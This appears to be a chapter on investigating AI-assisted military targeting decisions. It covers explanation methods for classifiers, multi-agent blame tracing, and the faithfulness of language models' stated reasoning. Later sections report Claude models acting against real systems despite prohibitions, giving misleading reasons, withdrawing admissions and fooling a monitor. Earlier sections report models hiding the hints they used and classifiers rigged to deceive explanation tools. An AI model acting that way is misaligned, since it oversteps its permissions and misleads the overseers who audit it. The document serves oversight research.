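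Current models' answers vary noticeably from one try to the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test from Google, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The best five models got 96 to 98 per cent of single answers right, but their chance of getting a whole group right, with four tries at each variant, averaged 85.8 per cent.

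If the errors had fallen at random, that chance would have been about 60 per cent (0.97 to the power of 16 is 0.61). Many errors must therefore recur on the same questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time and half from questions that it got right only sometimes. A replay will reproduce an error that occurs every time but may miss an intermittent one, so a single correct answer in a re-run doesn't rule out a model error. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong, so these error rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

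A model's failure on one variant also only weakly predicted its failure on the others. This makes counterfactual tests harder to interpret. Suppose a model stops calling a building a barracks when an auditor adds a report of playground markings. The content of the report may have changed the answer, or the model may be sensitive to any change in the text. The auditor should also try edits that ought to make no difference, such as reordering the sentences, and compare how often each kind of edit changes the answer.

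Most users reach the largest models through the developer's servers, where the developer can replace a model at any time. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to help select their questions in the summer of 2026. Google retired that model before they ran the final tests and was sending its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so they left Gemini 3.5 Flash out of the results. An investigator who asked for the old model by name would have tested the new one. A saved copy of the model would avoid this problem.

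### Audita and causes shared among several agents

A replay is harder when several AI agents give each other instructions. Du and Chen's Audita is a design for this case, meant mainly for factories where AI programs command robots. Each agent signs its messages, lists the earlier messages it is acting on and states the effect it intends. The system seals the messages with hashes. After an accident, the audit runs as follows:

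1. Trace the listed messages backwards from the accident.
2. Drop any command whose effect never reached it, such as an order that another agent cancelled.
3. Search for the smallest sets of remaining messages, or of required messages that nobody sent, whose reversal would have prevented the accident.
4. Re-run the events with each set reversed, and report only causes that pass.
5. Check whether each agent broke a duty that its operators had registered in advance.

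Suppose two planning programs each order a robot to speed up, and either order is enough to bring it too close to a worker. The smallest set of factors that must change to prevent the accident contains both orders, so each program gets a responsibility score of one half. In general, the score is 1 divided by the total number of factors in that set and any others that the test has to hold at their recorded values. On the simple models that Du and Chen use, the method finds the same causes as the NESS test. The scores aren't shares of blame and needn't add up to 1. A program that merely passed the orders on gets a score of 1, because the accident would not have happened without it, but Audita marks it as a relay. An agent counts as culpable only if it contributed to the accident and its own signed conduct broke a duty.

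Du and Chen tested Audita on simulated robot accidents, with 300 versions of each type. The table gives the error in the responsibility scores, where 0 is perfect. The "AI judge" is a language model that reads the whole log and names a culprit.

| Type of accident | Audita | AI judge | Removing one message at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two orders, each sufficient | 0.000 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| One real cause and an identical order that never took effect | 0.000 | 0.017 | 0.667 |
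| A required order to halt that nobody gave | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| A bad order passed down a chain | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.000 |

The last column shows the weakness of the but-for test in practice, since removing one message at a time does worst where either of two orders would have been enough. Audita's perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because Du and Chen built the test themselves and defined the right answers with the same measure of responsibility that Audita calculates, although they wrote separate code for each. They also based the test on 42 public records of robot accidents and found none in which two causes would each have been enough. In every record with several failures, the accident happened only because the failures occurred together.

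In 300 accidents with no culprit, Audita assigned no blame, while the AI judges named someone every time, even though their instructions allowed the answer "NONE". An armed force that asks a language model to read a log and say who was at fault should expect it to name someone even when nobody was.

In another test, language models worked in teams on school mathematics problems, and the researchers planted faults. Audita's average error was 0.159, compared with 0.589 for the AI judge. The advantage disappeared on 184 existing logs that nobody could re-run, where a reduced version of Audita picked the right agent 41 per cent of the time, compared with between 41 and 51 per cent for the AI judges.

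Audita's verdicts depend heavily on the duties that operators register. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of duty, leaving the facts the same, the finding of culpability changed in about 70 per cent of incidents. Each additional message also roughly doubles the search time, from about one second for eight messages to about a minute for 14. All the tests used simulations or text, without physical robots or weapons.

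Audita also can't detect influence that bypasses its record. When the researchers moved 31 per cent of the agents' coordination to unrecorded channels, Audita did not assign too much responsibility to any agent, but it missed some. A commander's spoken order to a drone operator would also be missing from the record.

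## Explanation methods for classifiers and why they can mislead

Before running a counterfactual test, an investigator has to choose which factor to change. A written rule uses only a few values, so the investigator can try them all. A 500 by 500 photograph has 250,000 pixels, and changing one rarely affects the result. Engineers have therefore developed methods that estimate which parts of an input most influenced a classifier's decision. These methods produce a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of a decision given after it was made. The explanation is faithful if it names the factors that actually produced the decision, rather than ones that are merely plausible.

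Suppose an image classifier gives a truck a score of 0.90 for "missile launcher", which is above its threshold of 0.80. The truck carries a long water tank and is standing on a concrete pad. An investigator wants to know whether the classifier mistook the tank for a missile tube or reacted to something else in the picture. (The truck and its scores are invented.)

### Four ways to explain one label

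| Method | Question it answers about the truck |
|---|---|
| Gradient map | Which pixels would change the score most if they became slightly brighter or darker? |
| LIME | Which regions raise or lower the score in a simple formula that imitates the classifier on similar images? |
| Shapley values | How much does each region add to the score, averaged over every order of revealing the regions? |
| Counterfactual example | What small change to the image would give it a different label? |

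A gradient heat map colours each pixel of an image by its gradient, the rate at which the classifier's score changes as that pixel gets brighter. The map can miss a region that the classifier relied on. If the score is already close to its maximum, making a tank slightly brighter may not raise the score further, so the tank looks unimportant.

Integrated Gradients avoids this problem by starting from a baseline, usually a black image, and blending in the real photograph in small steps. For each pixel, it multiplies the average gradient across these steps by the difference between the pixel's real value and its baseline value. These results add up to the difference between the two images' scores. But a black pixel in one of the truck's tyres gets zero, because it matches the baseline. Grad-CAM uses gradients from a late layer of the network and highlights a coarse region instead of single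 pixels.

LIME needs only the classifier's outputs. It divides the photograph into patches, hides various combinations of them and records the score each time. It then fits a formula in which every visible patch adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write the quantity to minimise as

Σ π(x′) × [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

Here f(x′) is the classifier's score for an altered image x′, g(x′) is the formula's score for it, and π(x′) gives more weight to images close to the original. Ω(g) penalises complicated formulas. A large weight on the patch with the tank means the classifier's scores in the sample tended to be higher when the tank was visible.

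Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. For a classifier, the players are features of the input and the payoff is the score. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, give the value of feature *i* as

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (|N| − |S| − 1)! ÷ |N|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

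N is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out *i*. v(S) is the score when only the features in S are visible. The fraction with the factorials gives every order of adding the features equal weight.

With only two features, the tank and the pad, there are four scores to measure:

| Visible | Score for "missile launcher" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Tank only | 0.30 |
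| Pad only | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.90 |

- Tank: ½ × [(0.30 − 0.10) + (0.90 − 0.40)] = 0.35
- Pad: ½ × [(0.40 − 0.10) + (0.90 − 0.30)] = 0.45

The two values add up to 0.80, the difference between the full score and the score with neither visible. Hiding the pad lowers the score by 0.60, as the table shows, which is more than the pad's Shapley value of 0.45. The two figures differ because the tank and the pad reinforce each other, and the Shapley calculation splits their joint effect equally. Hiding either one brings the score below the threshold, so both pass the but-for test, but this cannot be determined from the Shapley values alone.

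Even twenty patches give about a million combinations to score, so SHAP, the most widely used software for computing Shapley values, estimates them from a sample of those combinations.

A counterfactual example is an altered image, as close as possible to the original, that gets a different label. Software searches for the alteration, whereas in a counterfactual test the investigator chooses it. For a photograph of a truck on a pad, the search might return the same truck on grass, which would suggest that the pad influenced the label. It might also return the original photograph with a faint pattern of noise that no camera would produce, so the investigator needs to restrict the search to realistic images. Even a realistic example shows only one of possibly many ways to change the label.

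### Heat maps of untrained networks

A heat map of the truck can look convincing just because it shows the truck's outline. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. By the end the network had lost everything it had learned, so a faithful map should have changed completely.

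Randomising the network's layers changed the plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps. It barely changed the maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative gradients, or from its combination with Grad-CAM. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after many layers had been randomised. The ranking of the pixels from most positive to most negative lost its correlation with the original almost at once, but a person looking at the map would not have noticed.

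In another test, networks trained on shuffled labels memorised more than 95 per cent of their training examples but could only guess on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits. An edge detector, which traces outlines without any trained model, produced pictures much like some of the heat maps.

The test's result also depends on the pictures used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with pictures that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed on these pictures and did as well as plain gradients. A method may therefore fail on a photograph of one bird partly because the picture contains nothing else to highlight. An investigator can still run the test on the classifier under audit, and should distrust any map that looks the same after the weights are randomized.

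### Hidden factors and conflicting explanations

Slack and colleagues built classifiers that decided purely by race or sex but concealed this from the explanation methods LIME and SHAP. They used three public datasets, on criminal defendants, crime in American communities and loan applicants. LIME and SHAP work by altering real cases, and the altered cases often look unlike any real one. Each classifier included a component that recognised altered cases and applied a harmless rule to them, while real cases were still decided by race or sex.

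When the attack used one harmless feature as a decoy, LIME ranked the decoy first for every test case in two datasets and for 91 per cent in the third. The attack worked somewhat less well on SHAP, removing race or sex from first place in 84 to 100 per cent of cases with one decoy, but in only 67 and 71 per cent with two. Disguising the classifiers from SHAP also changed some of their decisions, so they made the original discriminatory decision in only 75 to 91 per cent of real cases.

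Only a dishonest supplier would do this on purpose, but the same weakness affects systems from honest suppliers. An image of a truck with a grey rectangle in place of its tank is unlike anything in an ordinary training set, so the classifier's score for it may be a poor guide to how it classifies real trucks.

Different methods can also give different explanations of the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered such disagreements. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. On photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked the regions of an image in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. But Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, produced almost uncorrelated rankings of individual pixels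 (0.001). When the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, in 86 per cent of responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know.

Agreement between LIME and SHAP offers limited reassurance, because both methods hide patches of the input image and can share the same error. Developers can also train a model so that explanation methods agree about it, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed. An investigator examining such a model would learn little more from two agreeing methods than from one. The paper treats explanations only as signals to use alongside other checks.

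### Proofs that attribution has limits

These experiments did not rule out a better method, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) showed that no method in a large family, which includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can solve the problem. In these methods, the attributions add up to the difference between the model's score for an input and a baseline score. If the model adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own effect.

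Suppose an investigator uses such an attribution to decide whether the score responds to small changes in the tank's brightness. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a response that exists, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting that there is none. For models as flexible as neural networks, the theorem gives

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

in the worst case, which is no better than guessing. The reason is that the attribution also depends on the baseline. Two classifiers can react in opposite ways to small changes in the truck photograph and still give the tank the same attribution, because they differ in how they treat images far from it.

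A worst-case theorem might not matter much for real networks, so the researchers also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether attributions could predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, such as plain gradients and LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on the three image datasets every method was close to guessing.

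Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the model again, many times. For ten features, they calculated that about 20,000 runs would detect, without false alarms, more than 90 per cent of cases in which a 5 per cent change in the features moves the output by over 1 per cent. This assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change. An investigator can do 20,000 runs with access to the model, but none with only a printed heat map.

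If nearly all the launchers in the training set stood on concrete pads, a network could learn to rely mainly on the launcher or mainly on the pad and do equally well in tests. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features tend to occur together like this, no ranking of them can be at once faithful to the model, stable when developers retrain it, and complete in the sense of ranking every feature. In 68 per cent of the 77 public datasets the paper surveyed, retraining with a different random seed could change the ranking.

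Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions over at least 25 retrained models, which makes the ranking stable but leaves interchangeable features tied. This is sensible for studying a dataset but less useful after a strike, because only one of the 25 models would have labelled the truck. The proof matters more to an investigator if the contractor has retrained the classifier since the incident, because an explanation of the new copy may rank the tank and the pad in the opposite order.

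### Attribution research in 2025 and 2026

Recent versions of Integrated Gradients use image-generating models to produce more realistic steps between the baseline and the photograph. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, found these models unnecessary. Across three image datasets and two classifiers, a straight path from a baseline of random noise did as well or better. Averaging over several noise baselines ranked first among 15 methods on seven of nine measures. Most of the improvement over older maps thus came from dropping the black baseline, so anyone who submits a heat map as evidence should state which baseline it used.

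*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several tests of faithfulness that are not equivalent and can conflict. One removes the highest-ranked features and measures how far the score falls, while another keeps only those features and measures how much of the score remains. In the truck example, removing the pad lowers the score by 0.60, but keeping only the pad leaves a score of 0.40. A contractor's claim that its heat maps are "faithful" therefore means little unless the contractor names the test.

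*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard. An attribution must predict what happens when the input changes, and developers must have trained the model to handle such changes. The second condition addresses the problem of the grey rectangle, because a model trained on images with hidden patches has learned how to treat them.

Researchers have also compared explanations with a model's internal states. An image reduced to its highlighted parts may get the original label through a different internal computation. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) checks for this by comparing the network's hidden activity on the full and reduced images. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to 116 internal features of a language model. The researchers strengthened or weakened each feature and measured the effect.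 SHAP's importance estimates correlated at only 0.26 to 0.28 with the measured effects and did not reliably predict whether a feature pushed the output up or down. The weights of a simple linear classifier trained on the same features predicted the direction better, with a correlation of 0.41. An investigator with access to a model's internals therefore has more to examine, but still has to test each suspected cause by changing it.

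### Radar images of military vehicles

Explanation methods have revealed the most about target recognition where researchers followed them with experiments. Much of this work uses synthetic aperture radar, which forms images of the ground from radar echoes, by day or night and in any weather. MSTAR, a public set of radar images from the 1990s, shows ten types of military vehicle, and recent networks identify the vehicle correctly in about 99 per cent of the images.

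Li and colleagues divided MSTAR images into the vehicle, its radar shadow and the surrounding ground, and calculated a Shapley value for each region. Across eight networks, the ground received 27 to 50 per cent of the credit, although it has nothing to do with the type of vehicle. Li and colleagues suspected that the networks were using the brightness of the ground relative to the vehicle, which differed between vehicle types. When they randomised this ratio, the ground's share fell. The largest networks still relied on the ground, apparently because they had memorised its texture.

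Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained networks on MSTAR images with the vehicle blanked out. The networks still identified the vehicle correctly 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 99.1 per cent for full images and 10 per cent for guessing. The background is therefore enough to identify many of the vehicles, but this result doesn't show that a network trained on full images uses it. Testing networks in different surroundings from those they were trained in gives better evidence of that. Shaya did this with a newer set of 40 civilian vehicle types, training networks in simple surroundings and testing them in cluttered ones. Accuracy was 22.8 per cent with full images and 30.8 per cent with only the vehicle visible, so the background had misled the networks.

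Shaya cites a 2018 study in which Grad-CAM heat maps had already suggested that a network relied on the background for six of the ten MSTAR vehicles. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) faults Grad-CAM for sometimes focusing on background areas and credits its own method with locating the target accurately. But if the classifier uses the background, a faithful map should highlight it, and a method that always highlights the vehicle would hide this fault from investigators.

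Some causes of error don't appear in a heat map. In another of Shaya's experiments, 10 of the 40 vehicle types had no training images from the radar's viewing angle, and the nearest angle in their training images was 45 degrees away. The network misidentified 89.5 per cent of the images of those 10 types as one of the other 30. A map might show which part of the truck resembled a launcher, but the investigator would have to check the training records to learn that the angle was missing.

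### Interpretable models instead of explanations

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that, given the weaknesses of post-hoc explanation, developers should instead build models whose reasoning people can follow from the start. An explanation that matched a black box in every case would be equivalent to the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. An interpretable model avoids this problem because its explanation is the calculation that produced the decision.

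In one of Rudin's examples, a photograph of a husky, the heat map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the one for "transverse flute". The maps show which part of the picture the network used, but not how it used that part to reach a label. Similarly, a heat map centred on the water tank could mean either that the classifier mistook the tank for a missile tube or that it correctly recognised a water tank but had learned to associate water tanks with launchers.

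The usual argument for black boxes is that they are more accurate. Krishna and colleagues note that deep neural networks often outperform simpler models, and in target recognition a less accurate model can get people killed. *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, which Rudin co-wrote, responds that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable alternative, so they don't know how much accuracy they would lose. An armed force could measure the difference for a particular task by ordering both kinds of model and testing them on the same images. The test should include scenes absent from both models' training data, because a black box may get part of its advantage from the background, as the MSTAR results suggest.

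Rudin's argument is harder to apply to sensor data. In a loan application, a feature such as income has a clear meaning, so a short list of rules can be both accurate and readable. A single pixel or radar echo means almost nothing by itself, and the classifier has to combine thousands of them into shapes. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) points out that earlier attempts in radar recognition made the inputs interpretable but not the intermediate features that the network uses to decide. It proposes a network that breaks those features into understandable parts.

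*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes an image classifier designed to let people read off each patch's contribution. Its maps of these contributions changed greatly when the researchers randomised the weights, as they should. With such a classifier, the investigator would know, rather than estimate, that the patch with the concrete pad had raised the truck's score. The investigator might still not know what about the concrete mattered.

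Interpretability also doesn't make a model right. Patriot's written criteria for identifying missiles were readable, and they still fitted a British Tornado.

### Developers and users in combat

Early hopes for explainable AI went beyond finding faults in a system. In 2018, as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was about to assess the first phase of a large explainable AI programme, Salmanowitz suggested that commanders could use explanations to check a weapon's reasoning. Under this proposal, a weapon might fire only if its own explanation met certain criteria. Responsibility would also be easier to trace, because the people who approved the weapon would have seen in simulations how it made decisions.

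Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that explanations help the engineers who design and repair these systems much more than the troops who use them. If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read an explanation before it fires. A supervisor may have only seconds, which is too little time to read a complete explanation, and a short one may leave out the detail that the system got wrong. Explanations might also persuade commanders that anyone can operate the system after general training. Wood thinks crews instead need long practice with the particular system, so that they can predict when it will fail even if they cannot say why.

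The argument about time is strong for air defence but weaker for planned strikes. An analyst who has a day to review a proposed target could notice that the heat map is centred on the concrete pad and ask for another image. Wood's concern about false confidence still applies, because the analyst might take a map centred on the tank as confirmation that the tank is a missile tube.

Developers are in a better position because they can act on an explanation and measure the result. *IRASNet* (2024), which presents a radar classifier, uses SHAP to compare how much several networks relied on the ground around a vehicle. The new design reduced the ground's contribution to 0.06, compared with 0.20 to 0.36 for the alternatives. Its developers could then test whether it was also more accurate against unfamiliar backgrounds, and that test does not depend on SHAP being right.

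### Testing what an explanation suggests

An investigator can likewise use explanations to generate hypotheses and replay to test them. Once the preserved classifier has reproduced the truck's original score of 0.90, the investigator runs several explanation methods and lists every region that any of them ranks highly. Disagreement between the methods is useful at this stage because it adds candidates to the list.

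Suppose the list contains the tank, the pad and a shadow. The investigator replaces each in turn with realistic material from the same sensor, such as grass in place of concrete, and reruns the classifier. Blanking out the region would be easier, but the blank area could itself change the score. As a control, the investigator also replaces patches of the same size elsewhere in the image. If grass under the truck lowers the score to 0.30 and the control changes leave it near 0.90, the pad contributed to the label.

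One image can't show whether this was peculiar to the scene. The investigator could take 100 photographs of ordinary trucks on grass, put a concrete pad under each and count the new "missile launcher" labels. If there were 60, compared with 3 for gravel, the classifier would tend to mistake trucks on concrete for launchers. The investigator could then check how many launchers and how many trucks in the training set stood on concrete. But if the score stayed at 0.90 without the pad, the investigator should drop the concrete hypothesis, even if many heat maps had highlighted the concrete.

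## Reasons given by language models and by people

A heat map can only mark part of a picture, but a language model, of the kind that already summarises documents for Maven, can explain in full sentences why it recommended a building as a target. Investigators can question the model about its answer, just as they interview the people involved. Both accounts are testimony, and models and people can both be wrong about their own reasons.

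Suppose an officer asks a model whether a building is a barracks and adds, "We're fairly sure it is." The model agrees, citing a perimeter wall and two parked trucks. An investigator wants to know whether the wall and the trucks led to that answer, or whether the officer's remark did. (The case is invented.)

### Reasoning before an answer and explanations after it

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each piece of text a model produces becomes part of the input for the next, so this reasoning can help cause the answer. If someone asks for an explanation afterwards, the model processes the earlier exchange again and writes an account of it. That account played no part in causing the answer, and nothing guarantees that it matches what happened the first time.

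An investigator needs to know which kind of text the armed force kept, because some products store only the model's final answer or show users a summary instead of the reasoning itself.

### Planted hints

Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested models' stated reasoning by planting cues in the prompts. In one version, the right answer to every worked example was "(A)", and the models chose (A) more often on new questions. In another, the prompt suggested an answer, which lowered one model's accuracy by about 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations for answers that followed a cue, and only one mentioned the cue.

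Those models reasoned in writing only because the prompt asked them to. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length. They asked each question with and without a hint, and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning disclosed the use of the hint in 25 per cent of those cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left this out tended to be longer than reasoning that disclosed it, so length is not evidence that reasoning is honest.

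Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. The models' admission rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and depended more on how developers had trained a model than on its size.

These rates determine how much an investigator can infer when the model's reasoning doesn't mention the officer's remark. Suppose the remark had an even chance of influencing the answer, and the model never mentions a remark it did not use. If the reasoning leaves the remark out, the chance that the remark influenced the answer falls as follows.

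| Model | Hints admitted | Chance of influence if the reasoning is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39% | 38% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash (lowest in Young's test) | 39.7% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (highest) | 89.9% | 9% |

If one of the first three models doesn't mention a factor in its explanation, that is almost no evidence that the factor didn't influence its decision. The omission is much stronger evidence for the fourth model, if it discloses such influences as often with target files as it did with quiz questions.

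That is doubtful, because the rates vary with the hint. In Young's study, the acknowledgement rate was 53.9 per cent for hints that gave someone's opinion, which most closely match the officer's remark, but only 35.5 per cent for hints that gave an earlier answer to the same question, which resemble an old assessment in a target file. The measurement is also rough, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

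In Young's keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. An armed force that stores only the answers may therefore lose most of the acknowledgements. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) also describes cases in which a model used a hint in a question while denying that it had seen one.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The officer's remark might have made the model look harder for signs of a barracks, and the wall and the trucks might then have produced the answer. In that case, the stated reasons would be true but incomplete. This is a fair criticism of the hint test as a measure of honesty, but it helps the investigator less, because the remark still matters if the model would have answered differently without it.

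### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

Researchers can also alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives a simple version of this test, in which a statement was not a reason for the answer if replacing it with its opposite leaves the answer the same. An investigator could change "the site has a perimeter wall" to "the site has no perimeter wall" and let the model continue from there.

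*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which planted errors in models' reasoning, found that the difficulty of the task affects how much the reasoning matters. According to earlier work reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer, but a model may keep writing long after it has settled on one. The chain of thought is therefore probably better evidence of how a model reached its answer when it has to combine dates from six reports than when it attaches a label it could have given at once.

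Models also give unfaithful reasoning when no hints have been planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites models that answered "Yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X, and gave an argument each time.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes a failure closer to intelligence work, in which models departed from source documents they were supposed to follow. With sources the paper classed as opposing, a Claude Sonnet model generated an argument in 65.1 per cent of cases that the source was misinformation, and then departed from it. GPT-4o typically failed by departing from the source without mentioning it, while DeepSeek-V3 stayed faithful in 81.3 per cent of cases. All three models are now old, but reviewers still face the problem that reasoning like the Claude model's looks responsible, and only someone who also has the original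 instruction can see the fault. An investigator therefore needs both the instruction and the source documents to judge a model's reasoning.

### Models' reports of their internal states

An investigator might ask the model, "Did the officer's remark influence you?" The answer is useful only if the model has some access to its own processing. Lindsey tested for such access in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) by adding the pattern of internal activity for a concept to a model while it did something else, then asking whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. To count as introspection, a report had to be accurate, depend on the internal state, and not come from the model reading its own earlier output. Lindsey accepts that some apparent introspection is confabulation, a false account given without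 intent to deceive.

Later results conflict. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) changed models' hidden states while keeping the visible text the same, and traced the models' reports about those states to particular internal components. This supports a causal link between the states and the reports. But Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that models could not reliably distinguish a change to their internal state from a change to the input, so the models may detect only that something is unusual.

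In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers gave models an artificial "pain" state that changed their behaviour and was still detectable inside them where they formed their answers. In almost every test, the models reported the state no more often than matched controls did; the one exception was an excess of 2.2 percentage points. With training, a model could name the state without error, so the information was there. For an investigator, a model's statement that something did not influence it is therefore weak evidence, even if nothing in its training encourages it to hide the influence.

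### Anthropic's audit of its own models

In 2026 Anthropic had to explain why several Claude models had acted against real outside systems during security tests. The instructions described a fictional exercise and ruled out internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. In July the company reported that the models appeared to have believed the targets were simulated, because they repeatedly called them simulated in their reasoning. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew this explanation. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

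The transcripts recorded every action and the reasoning before it, so they were good evidence of what the models did and the reasons they gave. To find out whether those were the real reasons, Anthropic's investigators cut the transcripts off at chosen points, edited them, and let the models continue.

| Model | Reason in its transcript | What changed when investigators edited the transcript |
|---|---|---|
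| Claude Mythos 5 | The systems were simulated | Signs of a real system raised the share of runs that mentioned this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead in about 45% either way |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was real but part of the exercise | Further proof that it was real made almost no difference (69% and 67% went ahead); a notice forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and a direct prohibition to zero |
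| An internal research model | The internet was a sealed copy | It always backed off when investigators started its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never when they started it with the opposite |

Opus 4.7's stated reason held up fairly well, since its behaviour depended on whether it appeared to have permission, but Mythos 5's stated reason did not. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each piece of evidence by itself, judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, the model made that judgement for about 1 per cent of actions. It could recognise the evidence, but its preceding work biased how it read it. Its belief about whether the system was real still had some effect, because it always abandoned its original route when a line in the transcript stated outright that the system was real.

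The transcript of the research model could mislead a reader in the opposite direction, because it ends with the model recognising a real company and stopping, as if a safeguard had worked. When investigators re-ran that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of runs.

Follow-up questions gave less stable results. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of answers, but in 27 per cent when the question described the answer as a private note. When investigators asked why it was continuing after it had admitted some risk, it withdrew the admission in 56 per cent of cases. Opus 4.7 initially claimed permission in 75 per cent of answers, but always conceded that it had none when investigators asked who had granted it. The model may have correctly reconsidered, or it may have taken the pointed question as a hint.

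Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. For 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the translation suggested they were real. But these translations can also be confabulated, and the company treats the result as weak evidence. It found no single cause in the models' training, although it thinks leaving out some exercises meant to teach appropriate limits probably made Mythos 5 worse. Its researchers disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

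One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50 per cent when it could not. The reasoning had led the monitor to treat the actions as having no real consequences. Stated reasons may sway a human reviewer just as easily, so an inquiry should have someone assess the recorded actions before reading any of the reasons.

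Anthropic was investigating its own product, so it had the same conflict of interest as a commander investigating their own unit. It published the Mythos 5 transcript and gave METR, a non-profit research group, access for a separate investigation. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to conduct or closely review inquiries into the most serious cases.

### Answers that do not match actions

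The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) investigated another incident involving Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 test runs. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI did not know at first when the model had understood that its actions were real.

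Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary from which the model resumed its work. These suggested or stated that the person it was targeting was real and had nothing to do with the test. The more of them the summary contained, the more often the model answered, when asked, that continuing would harm a real person. When it resumed the task instead of being asked, it continued in every run. After the researchers added an explicit instruction not to continue, it still did so in three of 25 runs.

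Six of the seven models the researchers tested showed a gap of this kind. Its size depended on the question, and the gap was clear in just three models when they were asked only whether the person was real. The researchers also found that Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments for its conclusion. For example, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the person was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too.

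If an investigator asks a targeting model in a fresh conversation whether a photograph taken 14 years ago is enough to identify a barracks, the model may sensibly answer "no". But that answer is weak evidence of what the model does with the same photograph halfway through a list of 1,000 targets.

### How people explain their own choices

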